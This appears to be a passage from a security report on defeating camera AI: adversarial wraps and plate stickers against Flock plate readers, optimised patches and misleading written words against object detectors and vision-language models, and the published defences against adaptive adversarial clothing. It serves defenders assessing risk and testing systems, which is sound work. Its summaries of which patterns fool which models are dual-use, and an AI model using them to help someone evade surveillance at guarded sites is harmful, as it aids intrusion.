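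These results are more relevant to cameras on drones and tall masts than to gate cameras. A gate camera films the front or back of a vehicle from a few metres away, with the lights, windscreen and plate in view.

### The patterned Toyota

The best-known test on a working roadside camera was part of Bill Swearingen's noRecognition demonstration at Def Con. He covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles across the United States and compare their plates with police lists.

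According to Cluley, the camera recorded the car on video but the detection software logged nothing. The wrap left the number plate uncovered, so the reported failure was in finding the vehicle, the first of the four steps. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective, but acknowledged that the wheels had been a challenge.

Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) cautions that this was a single test. With one miss in one pass, the true miss rate could be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. Swearingen ran 31 million tests beforehand, but those were part of his search for a pattern. According to TechSpot, his system repeatedly changed a pattern and tried it against detection software. The tests therefore do not show how often a Flock camera misses the car.

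A fuller account in September was less favourable to the wrap. Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, had worked with Swearingen and tested the Yaris in stages. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera identified the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves no photograph if confidence is below 75%. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

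Carscoops doesn't describe a run in which an ordinary loud wrap covered the same areas. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them with any material might have lowered the camera's confidence score. The last run therefore shows that the camera can miss a car, but not how much the computed pattern contributed.

The accounts also don't make clear what evidence would remain if the software missed a vehicle. Cluley writes that the camera recorded the car at Def Con, so someone could find it in the recording later. If a camera saves a photograph only when the software detects a vehicle, as Swearingen claims, there may be no image of a missed car. Operators of such cameras should check whether the cameras also keep continuous video.

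Neither TechSpot nor Carscoops reports a reply from Flock to the Toyota tests. Flock has publicly defended its plate matching in a separate dispute about a wrongful police stop.

### Patterns on the plate itself

The musician and engineer Benn Jordan attacked the later steps with software that generates patterns to put on a number plate. People can still read the plate. According to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S.*, the targets were YOLOv8, a general detector that developers can train to find plates, and OpenALPR, a plate-reading program. The article reports that the targeted software either misread the plate or failed to detect it.

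Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, from December 2025, reports that the software usually takes the plate for something else and doesn't record it. At a gate, a plate that the software doesn't find leads to a check, but a misread plate may not.

Neither article reports a success rate, distance or lighting conditions, and the two named targets are programs rather than complete cameras. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for adversarial clothing, which several teams have tested on video with random patterns for comparison. A commercial plate camera may light the plate with infrared, under which printed colours can lose contrast. A useful trial would involve driving cars with altered and unaltered plates past the same camera many times and counting missing, rejected and wrong numbers separately.

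### Wrong numbers on the road

Plate readers make consequential errors without any attack. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites a California police department's 2024 analysis, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent to police. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Flock cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time. This appears to be a looser version of the same finding, but it describes all plate reads, while OPB's figure covers only alerts.

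Because wanted cars are rare, a camera that reads almost every plate correctly can still send mostly false alerts. Suppose a camera reads 10,000 plates and gets 9,900 of them right. Two of the correctly read plates are on the police list, and five of the 100 misread numbers happen to match other entries on it. Five of the camera's seven alerts, or 71%, then come from misreads, even though it read 99% of plates correctly.

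A match can also be wrong when the plate reader has read the characters correctly. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a driver whom police stopped because the system was looking for "34 DTM" and the car's plate was 34 10 DTM. Flock replied that its software had correctly read the characters it was asked to find. It may have, but the search accepted an incomplete number as a match. If the two missing digits can be anything, 100 plates fit. The driver also quotes a police officer as saying that four other cars with similar numbers were being tracked in Minnesota that week.

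Jalopnik also cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. That figure does not separate misread plates from mistakes in the list, such as a recovered car still listed as stolen. A gate has the same weakness if its list still includes a contractor who finished work last year.

### Florida's law on altered plates

According to Carscoops, Florida has updated its law on obscured plates, which now covers devices that interfere with a plate's legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record any of its features. A plate that people can read may therefore still be illegal if a camera cannot record it properly. A driver could go to jail for using such a device.

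This wording would probably cover Jordan's decal. The repair-rights campaigner Louis Rossmann objects that it criminalises tools that challenge surveillance even when they hide nothing from people and play no part in another crime. A body wrap, by contrast, does not alter the plate, and Cluley writes that it is not yet clear whether such a wrap might become an offence.

The law gives police a reason to act against someone with an altered plate, but it would hardly deter a person who already plans to break into a guarded site. The site's operator can refuse entry to any vehicle whose plate has a cover or sticker, and guards can enforce this rule by looking at the plate up close.

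### Why a guarded gate is different

None of these demonstrations took place at a guarded gate, so their effect there depends on how the gate works. At a typical high-security entrance, the vehicle stops at a closed barrier, and guards check the driver's credentials and whether the site expects the visit, then search the vehicle before letting it in. Many gates also detect a waiting vehicle with a wire loop under the road, which responds to metal regardless of the paintwork.

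A wrap like the Toyota's would achieve little here. Even if the camera's software missed the car, the guard would still see it at the barrier, with its extraordinary pattern and covered windows. The wrap could matter more on an access road outside the gate, where a camera is meant to give early warning of approaching vehicles and no one is close enough to see them.

Guards also tend to check a vehicle when its plate can't be read, since the system has no number to match. This protects the site only if the manual check is at least as strict as the automatic one. If mud and low sun cause 20 rejected reads a day, guards may start to assume the plate reader is at fault and raise the barrier after a quick glance. Supervisors should count rejected reads and also check how guards handle them.

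A plausible misread is more dangerous because it can remove a check. Suppose a site gives authorised vans a shorter search, and the software misreads an unlisted vehicle's plate as the number of an authorised van. The guard sees a green light and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

A misread plate should rarely match an authorised one by accident. Plates with three letters and four digits allow about 176 million numbers, so if a site authorises 500 vehicles and misreads are random, only about one misread in 350,000 will match. But if the system allows one wrong character, perhaps so that drivers with dirty plates can get in, it accepts 112 versions of each authorised number, and the chance rises to about one in 3,100. Real misreads are also not random, because plate readers confuse characters that look alike. Authorised numbers may also be similar to each other, since a company's vans may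 have consecutive plates. A site can limit this risk by requiring an exact match and sending near matches to a guard.

When a vehicle stops at the gate, the camera can take 30 pictures and the system can use the number it reads most often, which removes many mistakes caused by glare or motion. An altered plate is the same in all 30 pictures, however, so the software may misread it the same way each time and report the wrong number with great confidence. Agreement between pictures from one camera is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the plate.

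A better cross-check uses other features of the vehicle. Carscoops reports that Flock says its system can identify a vehicle's make, model, colour and body style, and a gate system could compare these details with its own records. If the number belongs to a white van but a red lorry is at the barrier, the system should call a guard. A guard can make the same comparison without such software if the screen shows a photograph of the expected vehicle beside the live picture.

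Tests of gate readers should count rejected reads and wrong reads separately, because a single accuracy figure combines them. For example, two readers might each handle 500 vehicles a day and get 98% of the numbers right. If the first rejects the remaining ten, guards have ten extra checks to make. If the second reports a wrong number for all ten, guards will probably catch most of them because the numbers are not on the list of authorised vehicles, but any vehicle whose misread number is on the list will pass as normal.

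Even a correct read shows only which plate is on the vehicle. Anyone on a public road can see a number plate, and a camera will read a copied plate correctly, so plate recognition cannot replace checking the driver and the load. It is safer to use it to bring up the matching record for the guard than to open the barrier.

Wrong plate numbers also cause trouble after the vehicle has entered. If the log shows a van that never came, guards responding to an alarm may look for the wrong vehicle, and they will be unable to match the real vehicle's entry to an exit when they count who is still inside. Periodically comparing the log with the gate video would find such errors, including those that caused no delay at the barrier.

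## Are open-vocabulary and vision-language systems harder to fool?

Some open-vocabulary and vision-language systems are harder to fool than ordinary detectors, but others fail about as often when researchers design a patch against them. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever the user types, such as "person" or "ladder". A vision-language model (VLM) describes a picture or video or answers questions about it. Security companies now sell both, mainly to search recordings and check alarms, but there seem to be no published tests of either on surveillance footage of people in adversarial clothing.

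### Matching pictures to words

An open-vocabulary detector turns the typed words and each region of the picture into vectors, then reports the regions whose vectors are most similar to the text's, rather than scoring a fixed list of classes. Re-identification software compares pictures of people in much the same way.

The comparison works because the software has learned from a huge number of captioned pictures. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known model of this type, gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. Many later systems reuse its image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors.

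A VLM passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. If the user asks where a person is, the VLM writes the coordinates of a box, often without a confidence score that a site could compare with a threshold.

A patch designer can attack these systems with the optimisation used against ordinary detectors by lowering a different score. For an open-vocabulary detector, that score is the similarity between the person's image region and the word "person". For a vision-language model, it is the probability that the model outputs the person's bounding box.

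### Where surveillance products use them

Axis' *Free-text search* (2026) describes a tool for searching recordings with phrases such as "a person in a red sweater". The camera first detects a moving object and selects one cropped picture of it. An open-source model, which Axis has tuned for surveillance, compares that picture with the phrase. If the camera never registers the person as a moving object, there is no picture of them to search. A pattern that only stops the camera from labelling someone a "person" may matter less, because the system also keeps objects of unknown type.

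Other products use a VLM to check alarms. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* describes a design in which the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO finds people, rules turn the detections into alerts, and a VLM reviews a clip of each alert to remove false ones. NVIDIA's *Blueprint Deep Dive* describes a similar system for access points that uses the conventional detector RT-DETR in the first step. NVIDIA also offers a version in which the VLM analyses the video continuously, which needs more computing power.

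VLMs also write summaries. Milestone Systems' *Milestone Launches Vision Language Model (VLM)* (2025) announced a tool that uses a model specialised in traffic to turn a video clip into text. The company cites early reports that the tool could reduce operators' "false alarm fatigue" by up to 30%, but doesn't explain how this was measured. The figure also doesn't measure missed intruders. Some cameras can run a VLM themselves if their processors are powerful enough, according to *How Vision System AIs Are Shifting from Classification to Understanding* in the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration.

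### Eleven models under the same attack

Liang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested three open-vocabulary detectors and five small VLMs alongside the three conventional detectors described earlier. They pasted each model's own patch onto the one person in each of 331 photographs and 999 street scenes. As before, the success rates exclude pictures in which a plain grey square alone hid the person.

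| Model | Type | Patch success, photographs | No box at all, photographs | Patch success, street scenes | People found in unaltered street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Conventional | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| YOLO26s | Conventional | 65.3% | 62.2% | 38.7% | 75.5% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Conventional | 61.9% | 53.5% | 80.4% | 65.8% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 75.2% |
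| GDINO-Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 89.8% |
| GDINO-Base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 40.2% | 90.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 51.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 90.3% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 86.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 87.8% |

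The open-vocabulary detectors differ in how hard they are to fool. YOLO-World was much harder to defeat than the conventional YOLO models, but it is also about eight times as large, so its open vocabulary may not be the reason. GDINO-Tiny, a small version of Grounding DINO, was about as vulnerable as RT-DETRv2.

The team used different confidence thresholds for open-vocabulary detectors (0.3) and conventional ones (0.5), which complicates this comparison. The patch's success against GDINO-Base rose steeply as the threshold increased, and NVIDIA's alert design sets Grounding DINO to 0.5 by default. NVIDIA's version may produce different scores, so the GDINO-Base results do not apply to it directly, but a site that uses the default should measure what the detector would catch at a lower threshold.

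The VLM results depend partly on how each model formats its answer. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special marker, so a patch that makes the marker unlikely removes the whole box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always return a box, but it may be in the wrong place. On street scenes, however, InternVL3-2B also failed mostly by misplacing boxes. If a misplaced box falls outside the alarm zone, an intrusion alarm will not go off.

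LFM2.5-VL-3B is the best evidence in favour of VLMs, because it found most people in unaltered street scenes and its patch rarely hid them. MiniCPM-V's low evasion rate is less useful because the model found only 366 of the 999 pedestrians behind the grey square, so the patch had few people left to hide.

Even the result for LFM2.5-VL-3B may not carry over to alarm systems, which have to decide whether anyone is there at all. The researchers asked the VLMs to locate a person in scenes that always contained one, and they asked no yes-or-no questions. A patch that leaves the box in place could still change a VLM's answer when it is asked whether anyone is there.

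The tests were also digital and white-box, so they did not measure whether the attacks work as printed patterns or transfer to other models. All the VLMs had fewer than four billion parameters, and larger ones might do better or worse.

Some of the photographs showed people in shirts designed to defeat older detectors. Without a new patch, every model found at least 95% of these people, and the three conventional detectors found all of them. A sales demonstration in which a VLM recognises someone in an old adversarial shirt is therefore no evidence that the VLM is better than a current detector.

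### The wording of the question

A site using an open-vocabulary detector must choose the phrases that describe its targets, and a poor choice can reduce accuracy even without an attack. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, tested four such detectors, without attacking them, using different phrases for the same thing, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". For Grounding DINO, the gap in average precision between the best and worst phrase was 23.4 points on COCO and 29.9 on LVIS, another set of labelled photographs. For OWLv2, it was only about five points on each.

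Those gaps are averages over 30 kinds of object, so they don't show how much the wording matters for people. But in one example, the detector OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person at a food truck for both "person" and "human", scoring it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, a search for "human" would have missed the person even though the detector had located them correctly.

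The wording of the request can also change how well a patch works. Liang and colleagues kept MiniCPM-V's patch fixed and rephrased the request in three ways. The patch's success rate rose from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%, even though they had designed it for the original wording. For InternVL3-2B, rephrasing lowered the success rate from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%. MiniCPM-V, the most robust VLM under the original wording, was therefore more vulnerable under one rephrasing than InternVL3-2B was under some of its rephrasings.

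Axis advises users to try other phrasing if a search gives poor results. That is sensible for an investigator searching recordings, who can see that the results are poor, but an operator may not know when an alarm has missed someone. Sites should therefore test the exact wording of an alarm query before using it and again whenever it changes. Running several phrases at once may help, but Thakur and Singhal found no way of combining the results that worked best for every detector and dataset.

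### Words in the picture

Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so models trained on them learn to connect written words with objects. This helps an operator search for a van by the company name on its side, but it also means a misleading word can change what the model reports.

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word on it, such as a clock with the word "taxi". Across 99 models that match pictures to text, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One version of CLIP's image encoder fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would have scored 50%. This encoder scored lower than that because the notes pulled it towards the wrong answer.

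VLMs that write answers varied widely in how much accuracy they lost. LLaVA models use that same CLIP encoder. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 97.5% to 58.4%, while the 34-billion-parameter version fell only from 99.0% to 84.9%. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 fell by about eight points and GPT-4o by less than three. A stronger language model can evidently make up for much of the encoder's weakness, but size alone doesn't guarantee this. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost more accuracy than the 4-billion-parameter one.

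The test was more likely to cause confusion than an ordinary security question, because the misleading word was always one of the two permitted answers. The photographs were also close-ups taken with phones. On the wide-angle camera described earlier, each letter of a four-letter word 40 centimetres wide would be about five pixels wide at 20 metres, and less than two after resizing. Legible text is a more realistic concern at doors and gates, where people and vehicles come close and often carry company names anyway.

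Liang and colleagues noticed that the patches they optimised against VLMs contained shapes resembling text, whereas those for detectors contained fine, busy patterns. This suggests that text-like shapes may exploit the same sensitivity as written words, but they did not test whether the shapes caused the failures.

### Descriptions of things that are not there

VLMs can also describe things that are not in the image. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* calls this perceptual hallucination and cites a benchmark in which even leading models often reported objects that weren't there. In an alarm summary, a sentence containing such a mistake is fluent and looks no different from a correct one.

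Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest figures from real surveillance video in *VESSI*. They asked four VLMs whether single frames showed particular crimes, such as fighting or burglary, and compared the answers with their own labels for 5,909 frames.

| Model | Flagged, activity visible | Flagged, activity not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA | 40.7% | 17.8% |
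| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% |

InstructBLIP caught nearly everything, but an operator would learn little from its alerts because it also flagged most of the other frames. On 50 videos of normal activity, it flagged 42% of frames, compared with 0.07% for Qwen2.5-VL. At one frame per second, even Qwen2.5-VL's rate would produce about 60 flagged frames per camera per day for each question.

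These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Recognising a fight in a single frame is also harder than recognising a person. The study used no adversarial patterns, so it shows how VLMs perform on surveillance footage but not how easily someone could evade them.

The wording of the question mattered here too. When the researchers asked LLaVA a broader question, it returned "uncertain" for 80% of frames, and their system treated that as no alert. A security system should send uncertain answers to an operator instead of discarding them.

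### Many products, few encoders

Training a large image encoder is expensive, so companies and researchers often build on an existing one. A weakness in a popular encoder can appear in products that otherwise have little in common. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a general vulnerability in CLIP and its consequences for VLMs built on it.

*VEAttack* (2025) used digitally altered pictures to attack only the image encoder of VLMs. Pictures designed against a hardened variant of CLIP lowered the average performance of VLMs that use CLIP by 58.5%. Pictures designed against ordinary CLIP had limited effect on hardened encoders, so a VLM with a hardened encoder is better protected against some attacks.

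Patches also transfer only partly between encoders in the CLIP family. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested such patches on infrared images. Patches designed against OpenAI's CLIP succeeded on average 31% to 51% of the time on the other encoders, while those designed against Meta's version averaged 13% to 28%.

Security products share components in the same way. Milestone built its model on NVIDIA's Cosmos Reason, and NVIDIA's access-control design uses Cosmos Reason2 to check alarms. The companies tune their models on different footage, which may make attacks less likely to transfer between them, but none of these sources measures by how much. A site that buys a second system to check the first should ask both vendors which base model and image encoder they use.

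### Can a VLM catch what a detector misses?

There are good reasons to think that vision-language models (VLMs) could sometimes be harder to fool. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that they generalise better than older analytics because they combine image recognition with knowledge from text. A VLM that had never seen a zebra might recognise one by knowing that zebras look like striped horses. Similarly, it might flag a cardboard box moving across a roundabout, which the system in the Marines' trial failed to do. Stanley also cites a test by the surveillance research firm IPVM, in which one VLM-based product gave some "incredibly impressive" results and some "incredibly bad" ones.

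The surroundings could also help, because a figure walking along a fence is probably a person whatever is printed on its shirt. But this requires the product to include the surroundings in the model's input. Axis warns that its search model may lack this context because it receives only cropped pictures of objects.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a VLM can find a person in real footage where a pattern hid them from a detector. The results from Liang and colleagues don't show this, because each model was tested on a patch designed to fool that same model. Vendors could run the experiment on footage from the crossing tests suggested earlier, adding empty scenes to count false alarms.

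Even a good VLM can't recover a missed person if it only reviews the detector's alerts. Suppose a detector finds someone in adversarial clothing on 20% of crossings, and a VLM would recognise them on 60%. If the VLM has to confirm each alert, the system reports at most 20% of crossings, and only 12% if the two fail independently. If the VLM analyses the video separately and either system can raise the alarm, they report at least 60% of crossings, and 68% if they fail independently.

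Continuous analysis costs more and adds the VLM's own false alarms. A cheaper option is to send the VLM one picture from each camera every few seconds, whether or not the detector has found anything. The interval would have to be shorter than the time an intruder needs to cross the camera's view.

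## Which defences work against an attacker who knows them?

No published defence reliably protects a person detector from an attacker who knows the defence and can cover most of the body with a pattern. But in simulated tests, the best defences raised a detector that had found almost nobody in adversarial clothes to an average precision (AP) of 55 to 70, even when the clothes targeted the defended detector. Many other defences perform well only against attacks that weren't adapted to them.

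### Where each defence acts

The largest family of defences searches the picture for regions that might contain an adversarial patch and blurs or blanks them before the picture reaches the detector. A method called LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, Jedi for areas with unusually disordered pixel values, and SAC and NAPGuard use a second network trained on examples of patches. NutNet uses a generative model of ordinary pictures to find regions that do not fit.

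A second family of defences limits unusually large values inside the detector. The network's layers describe each region of the picture with a list of numbers called a feature vector, and these vectors tend to have larger magnitudes where there is a patch. The FNC method therefore caps their magnitude. If ordinary regions produce magnitudes of up to 10 and a patch produces 40, a cap of 10 cuts the patch's magnitude by three-quarters and leaves the ordinary regions unchanged.

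In adversarial training, engineers add computed patterns to the training pictures but keep the correct boxes, so the detector learns to find people despite the patterns. Certified methods come with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can hide a given object in a given picture.

### Eleven defences on 94,000 pictures

The broadest comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, published in August 2025. Besides the iPhone photographs described earlier, Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch. They pasted these onto people in INRIA and COCO photographs and tested nine uncertified defences on the resulting 94,000 pictures. They tested two certified defences separately.

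Without a defence, the mean AP for people was 30.74. NutNet raised it to 76.53, PAD to 76.12 and NAPGuard to 75.94, while the weakest of the nine defences raised it to 56.23. NutNet's worst result for any combination of detector and attack was 55.79, and another defence's was 6.43. However, NutNet lowered YOLOv7's mean AP from 65.14 to 63.66, so a site cannot assume that the best defence on average will improve its own detector.

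PAD took about 30 seconds to process each picture. In that time, a camera taking five pictures a second would produce 150 more. NutNet took about 70 milliseconds per picture.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet best restored the detection of people, leaving the fewest successful attacks. In the real photographs, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and masked them. A vendor's figure for how many patches its product finds is therefore a poor indicator of how many intruders it would detect.

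Most defences had more trouble locating natural-looking patches than loud ones. Zheng and colleagues traced this to the data distribution, meaning the overall range of colours, shapes and textures. Loud patches were statistically similar to one another, and natural-looking ones were further from them, so a defence trained on loud patches did not recognise natural-looking ones. Researchers had often thought that fine detail made loud patches easier to locate, but the study found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds.

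Natural-looking patches did not necessarily hide people better. One type left AP at 73.48 without any defence, so NutNet had little lost accuracy to restore, and it raised AP to 80.5. Against one of the loud patches, NutNet raised AP from 36.57 to only 68.03.

The results of retraining the defences on more varied patches support the data-distribution explanation. NAPGuard's AP against one natural-looking type rose from 71.37 to 85.71. SAC's AP against Wu and colleagues' 2019 pattern, which was not in the new training data, rose from 4.17 to 71.29. *The Unseen Adversaries* also identifies unfamiliar patches as a general weakness of defences.

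Adaptive attacks bypassed several of the nine defences, SAC most easily, but hardly affected PAD. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large, complex segmentation model, which makes it difficult to calculate how to change a patch to evade the defence. DIFFender has a similar advantage because it adds random noise. But a better method of attack could remove this difficulty, so it is weaker protection than a detector that still works when the calculation succeeds. Jedi's protection is sounder, at least against patches, because making a patch less disordered to evade it also makes the patch less effective.

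### One set of clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, published in October 2025, reports much less encouraging results. Wei Zhang and colleagues made a shirt and trousers and filmed two people wearing them while turning in circles. They tested the detector Faster R-CNN without a defence and with each of nine defences, seven of which are in this table.

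| Defence | ASR, clothes designed against the undefended detector | ASR, single set designed against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (masking) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS (masking) | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi (masking) | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| SAC (masking) | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard (masking) | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC (feature limits) | 95.3% | 98.4% |

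The single set of clothes had a success rate of 96.06% against the undefended detector according to the paper's abstract, and 96.09% according to its results table. Against the nine defended detectors, the success rate was at least 64.84%. For every set of clothes the team made, the success rate against SAC and NAPGuard was the same as against the undefended detector, so these two defences apparently detected nothing useful to mask.

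Adaptive testing matters because it can reveal failures that the first column does not show. A different set of clothes, designed against the adversarially trained detector alone, defeated it in 76.6% of frames. A buyer who saw only the first column would conclude that adversarial training had almost solved the problem.

The test was only partly white-box. The team designed the single set of clothes using full knowledge of the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC. They did not use the other seven defences in the design, but these all protected the same Faster R-CNN. The results therefore show that the clothes transferred between defences, but not that they would work on an unknown detector. An attack aimed directly at one of those seven defences might do better.

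The percentages are also less precise than they look. They are all consistent with a total of 128 frames, and because only two people wore the clothes, the footage is weak evidence of how well they would work on people of other builds. The main comparison was filmed from four metres. As in several of the studies described earlier, some frames counted as successes may have contained a misplaced box that would still trigger an alarm.

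### Why clothes defeat defences made for patches

Masking a small patch works because enough of the person remains visible. In the simplified detector described earlier, blanking a chest patch leaves a confidence of 0.82. If the pattern covers the shirt and trousers, even a perfect mask also hides the torso and legs, and confidence falls to 0.50. Software trained to find a compact square may also fail to find a pattern that covers the whole body.

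Caps on feature vectors limit the effect of each region but not the number of regions an attacker can cover. If each patterned region can add at most 0.1 of evidence against a person being present, a chest patch covering ten regions can add 1, which leaves a confidence of 0.62. Patterned clothes covering thirty regions can add 3, and because they also hide the torso and legs, confidence falls to 0.05.

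An experiment with FNC fits this explanation. Against patches of the usual size, the detector had an AP above 53 with FNC and 37.3 without it. Adaptive patches with sides 1.5 times as long, and so more than twice the area, removed FNC's advantage.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training copes better with clothes because it does not depend on finding the pattern. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of training patterns matters a great deal. Training on patches alone left Faster R-CNN with an AP below 2 against adversarial clothes. Adding faint noise over the whole picture and concentrating the patches on the areas that most affected the detector's errors raised this to between 56 and 60, and lowered AP on ordinary pictures by less than one point.

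Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined adversarial training with masking. The masking step measures contrast at several scales, from fine speckle to broad blotches, and blurs regions where it is unusually strong. An attacker can avoid the blurring by making the pattern fainter, but adversarial training resists faint patterns well, while the blurring handles the stronger patterns that adversarial training resists less well.

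The table gives AP under adaptive attack for Thys and colleagues' pattern, pasted onto photographs, and Hu and colleagues' two clothing designs, shown on computer-rendered people.

| Version of Faster R-CNN | Thys pattern | 2022 texture | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Earlier adversarial training (faint noise only) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
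| Zhang and colleagues, masking and training | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Neither team included the strongest known clothing attack in these tests. The 2022 texture has to repeat and the 2023 design has to look like camouflage, but the October 2025 clothes had no such restrictions. In simulation, an unrestricted texture lowered a detector with the earlier type of adversarial training to an AP of 5.97, compared with the 30.5 and 39.6 in the table. Zhang and colleagues write that no unconstrained clothing attack exists, but their lead author had published one the year before.

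The real-world evidence is also limited. Zhang and colleagues' combined defence had an AP of 100 on videos of people wearing both of Hu and colleagues' clothing designs, but the clothes were made to fool the undefended detector. Adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100 on the same videos, so the videos were too easy to show what masking added.

Results for Faster R-CNN may not hold for the detector a site uses. On the transformer DN-DETR, Li and colleagues' method reached only 16.8 against the 2022 texture. Zhang and colleagues' hardened version of YOLOv8 had an AP of 64.7 on ordinary pictures, compared with 96.1 for their hardened Faster R-CNN. A site that chose this YOLOv8 would be better protected against a rare attack but would miss more people in ordinary clothes.

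### What a certificate guarantees

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a certified defence that works with any detector. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across a picture. Each line divides the picture into two parts, and the detector examines each part with the other blanked out, which makes 120 extra pictures. Any line that misses the patch leaves one part without any of the patch in it. If the detector finds the person in that part, nothing printed on the patch can prevent the detection.

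The certificate applies to one object in one picture, and only if the argument holds for every position the patch could take. Xiang and colleagues could certify only about 12% to 27% of objects, depending on the detector and the pictures, against a patch placed over the object and covering 1% of the picture. The rate rose to up to 71% for patches well away from the object, but adversarial clothes are always on the person. The certificate also requires only that a box cover some part of the object.

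A 1% limit is poorly suited to people in adversarial clothes. In a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a 1% square is 144 pixels wide. With the wide-angle camera described earlier, a person 20 metres away is 84 pixels tall, so the square could cover them completely and no guarantee is possible. At five metres the person is 336 pixels tall, and their clothes are too large to fit inside the square. A buyer should ask how large the certified patch is relative to a person at the distances the camera covers.

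Certified methods also did worse than the best uncertified ones against an actual attack. When Zheng and colleagues put one patch on each person, YOLOv3 had an AP of 69.2 with the certified ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with the uncertified NutNet. This is consistent with ObjectSeeker's proof, which covers only the certified objects but holds for every patch within the limit, including patches not yet invented.

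The extra pictures make ObjectSeeker slow, although its designers reached 25 pictures a second with eight graphics processors and other improvements. They suggest checking only some frames, or using the method on recorded video. An earlier method, *DetectorGuard* (2021), guarantees that it will either detect a certified object or raise an alert. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it raised false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of ordinary pictures. At one picture a second, a 1.4% rate would produce about 1,200 false alerts per camera per day.

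*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies more cases, but for classifiers that label a whole picture, so it does not guarantee that a detector will find a person.

### Checks over time and between sensors

A detector's results normally change little within half a second, so a sudden change can reveal a patch. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, a defence for vehicles, which compares the detector's output on two frames half a second apart. The average difference was 25.5 between two ordinary frames and 46.9 when one of the frames contained a patch.

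Individual pairs of frames vary around these averages. If the differences follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, a cut-off of 38 would miss about 3% of patches and flag about 2% of ordinary pairs. At two comparisons a second, that is almost 4,000 false flags per camera per day. This rate is workable for ADAV because a flag only starts a slower search for the patch, but it would be far too high for alarms sent to an operator.

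The check also suits a moving car better than a fixed camera. When a patch comes into a car's view, it can make the detector lose objects it had already found. At an empty fence, someone who arrives in adversarial clothes has never been detected, so the list of detections may stay empty. A better check there would compare the detector's output with simple motion sensing and flag any moving object the detector has not labelled. Foliage and animals would cause nuisance alarms, and a very slow intruder might not trigger the motion sensing.

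*AdROD* (2026), another defence for driving, located patches more precisely using changes over time than using the detector's uncertainty alone. Its evaluation includes adaptive attacks, which is unusual for this kind of check, but the patterns were digital and each frame contained only one attacked object.

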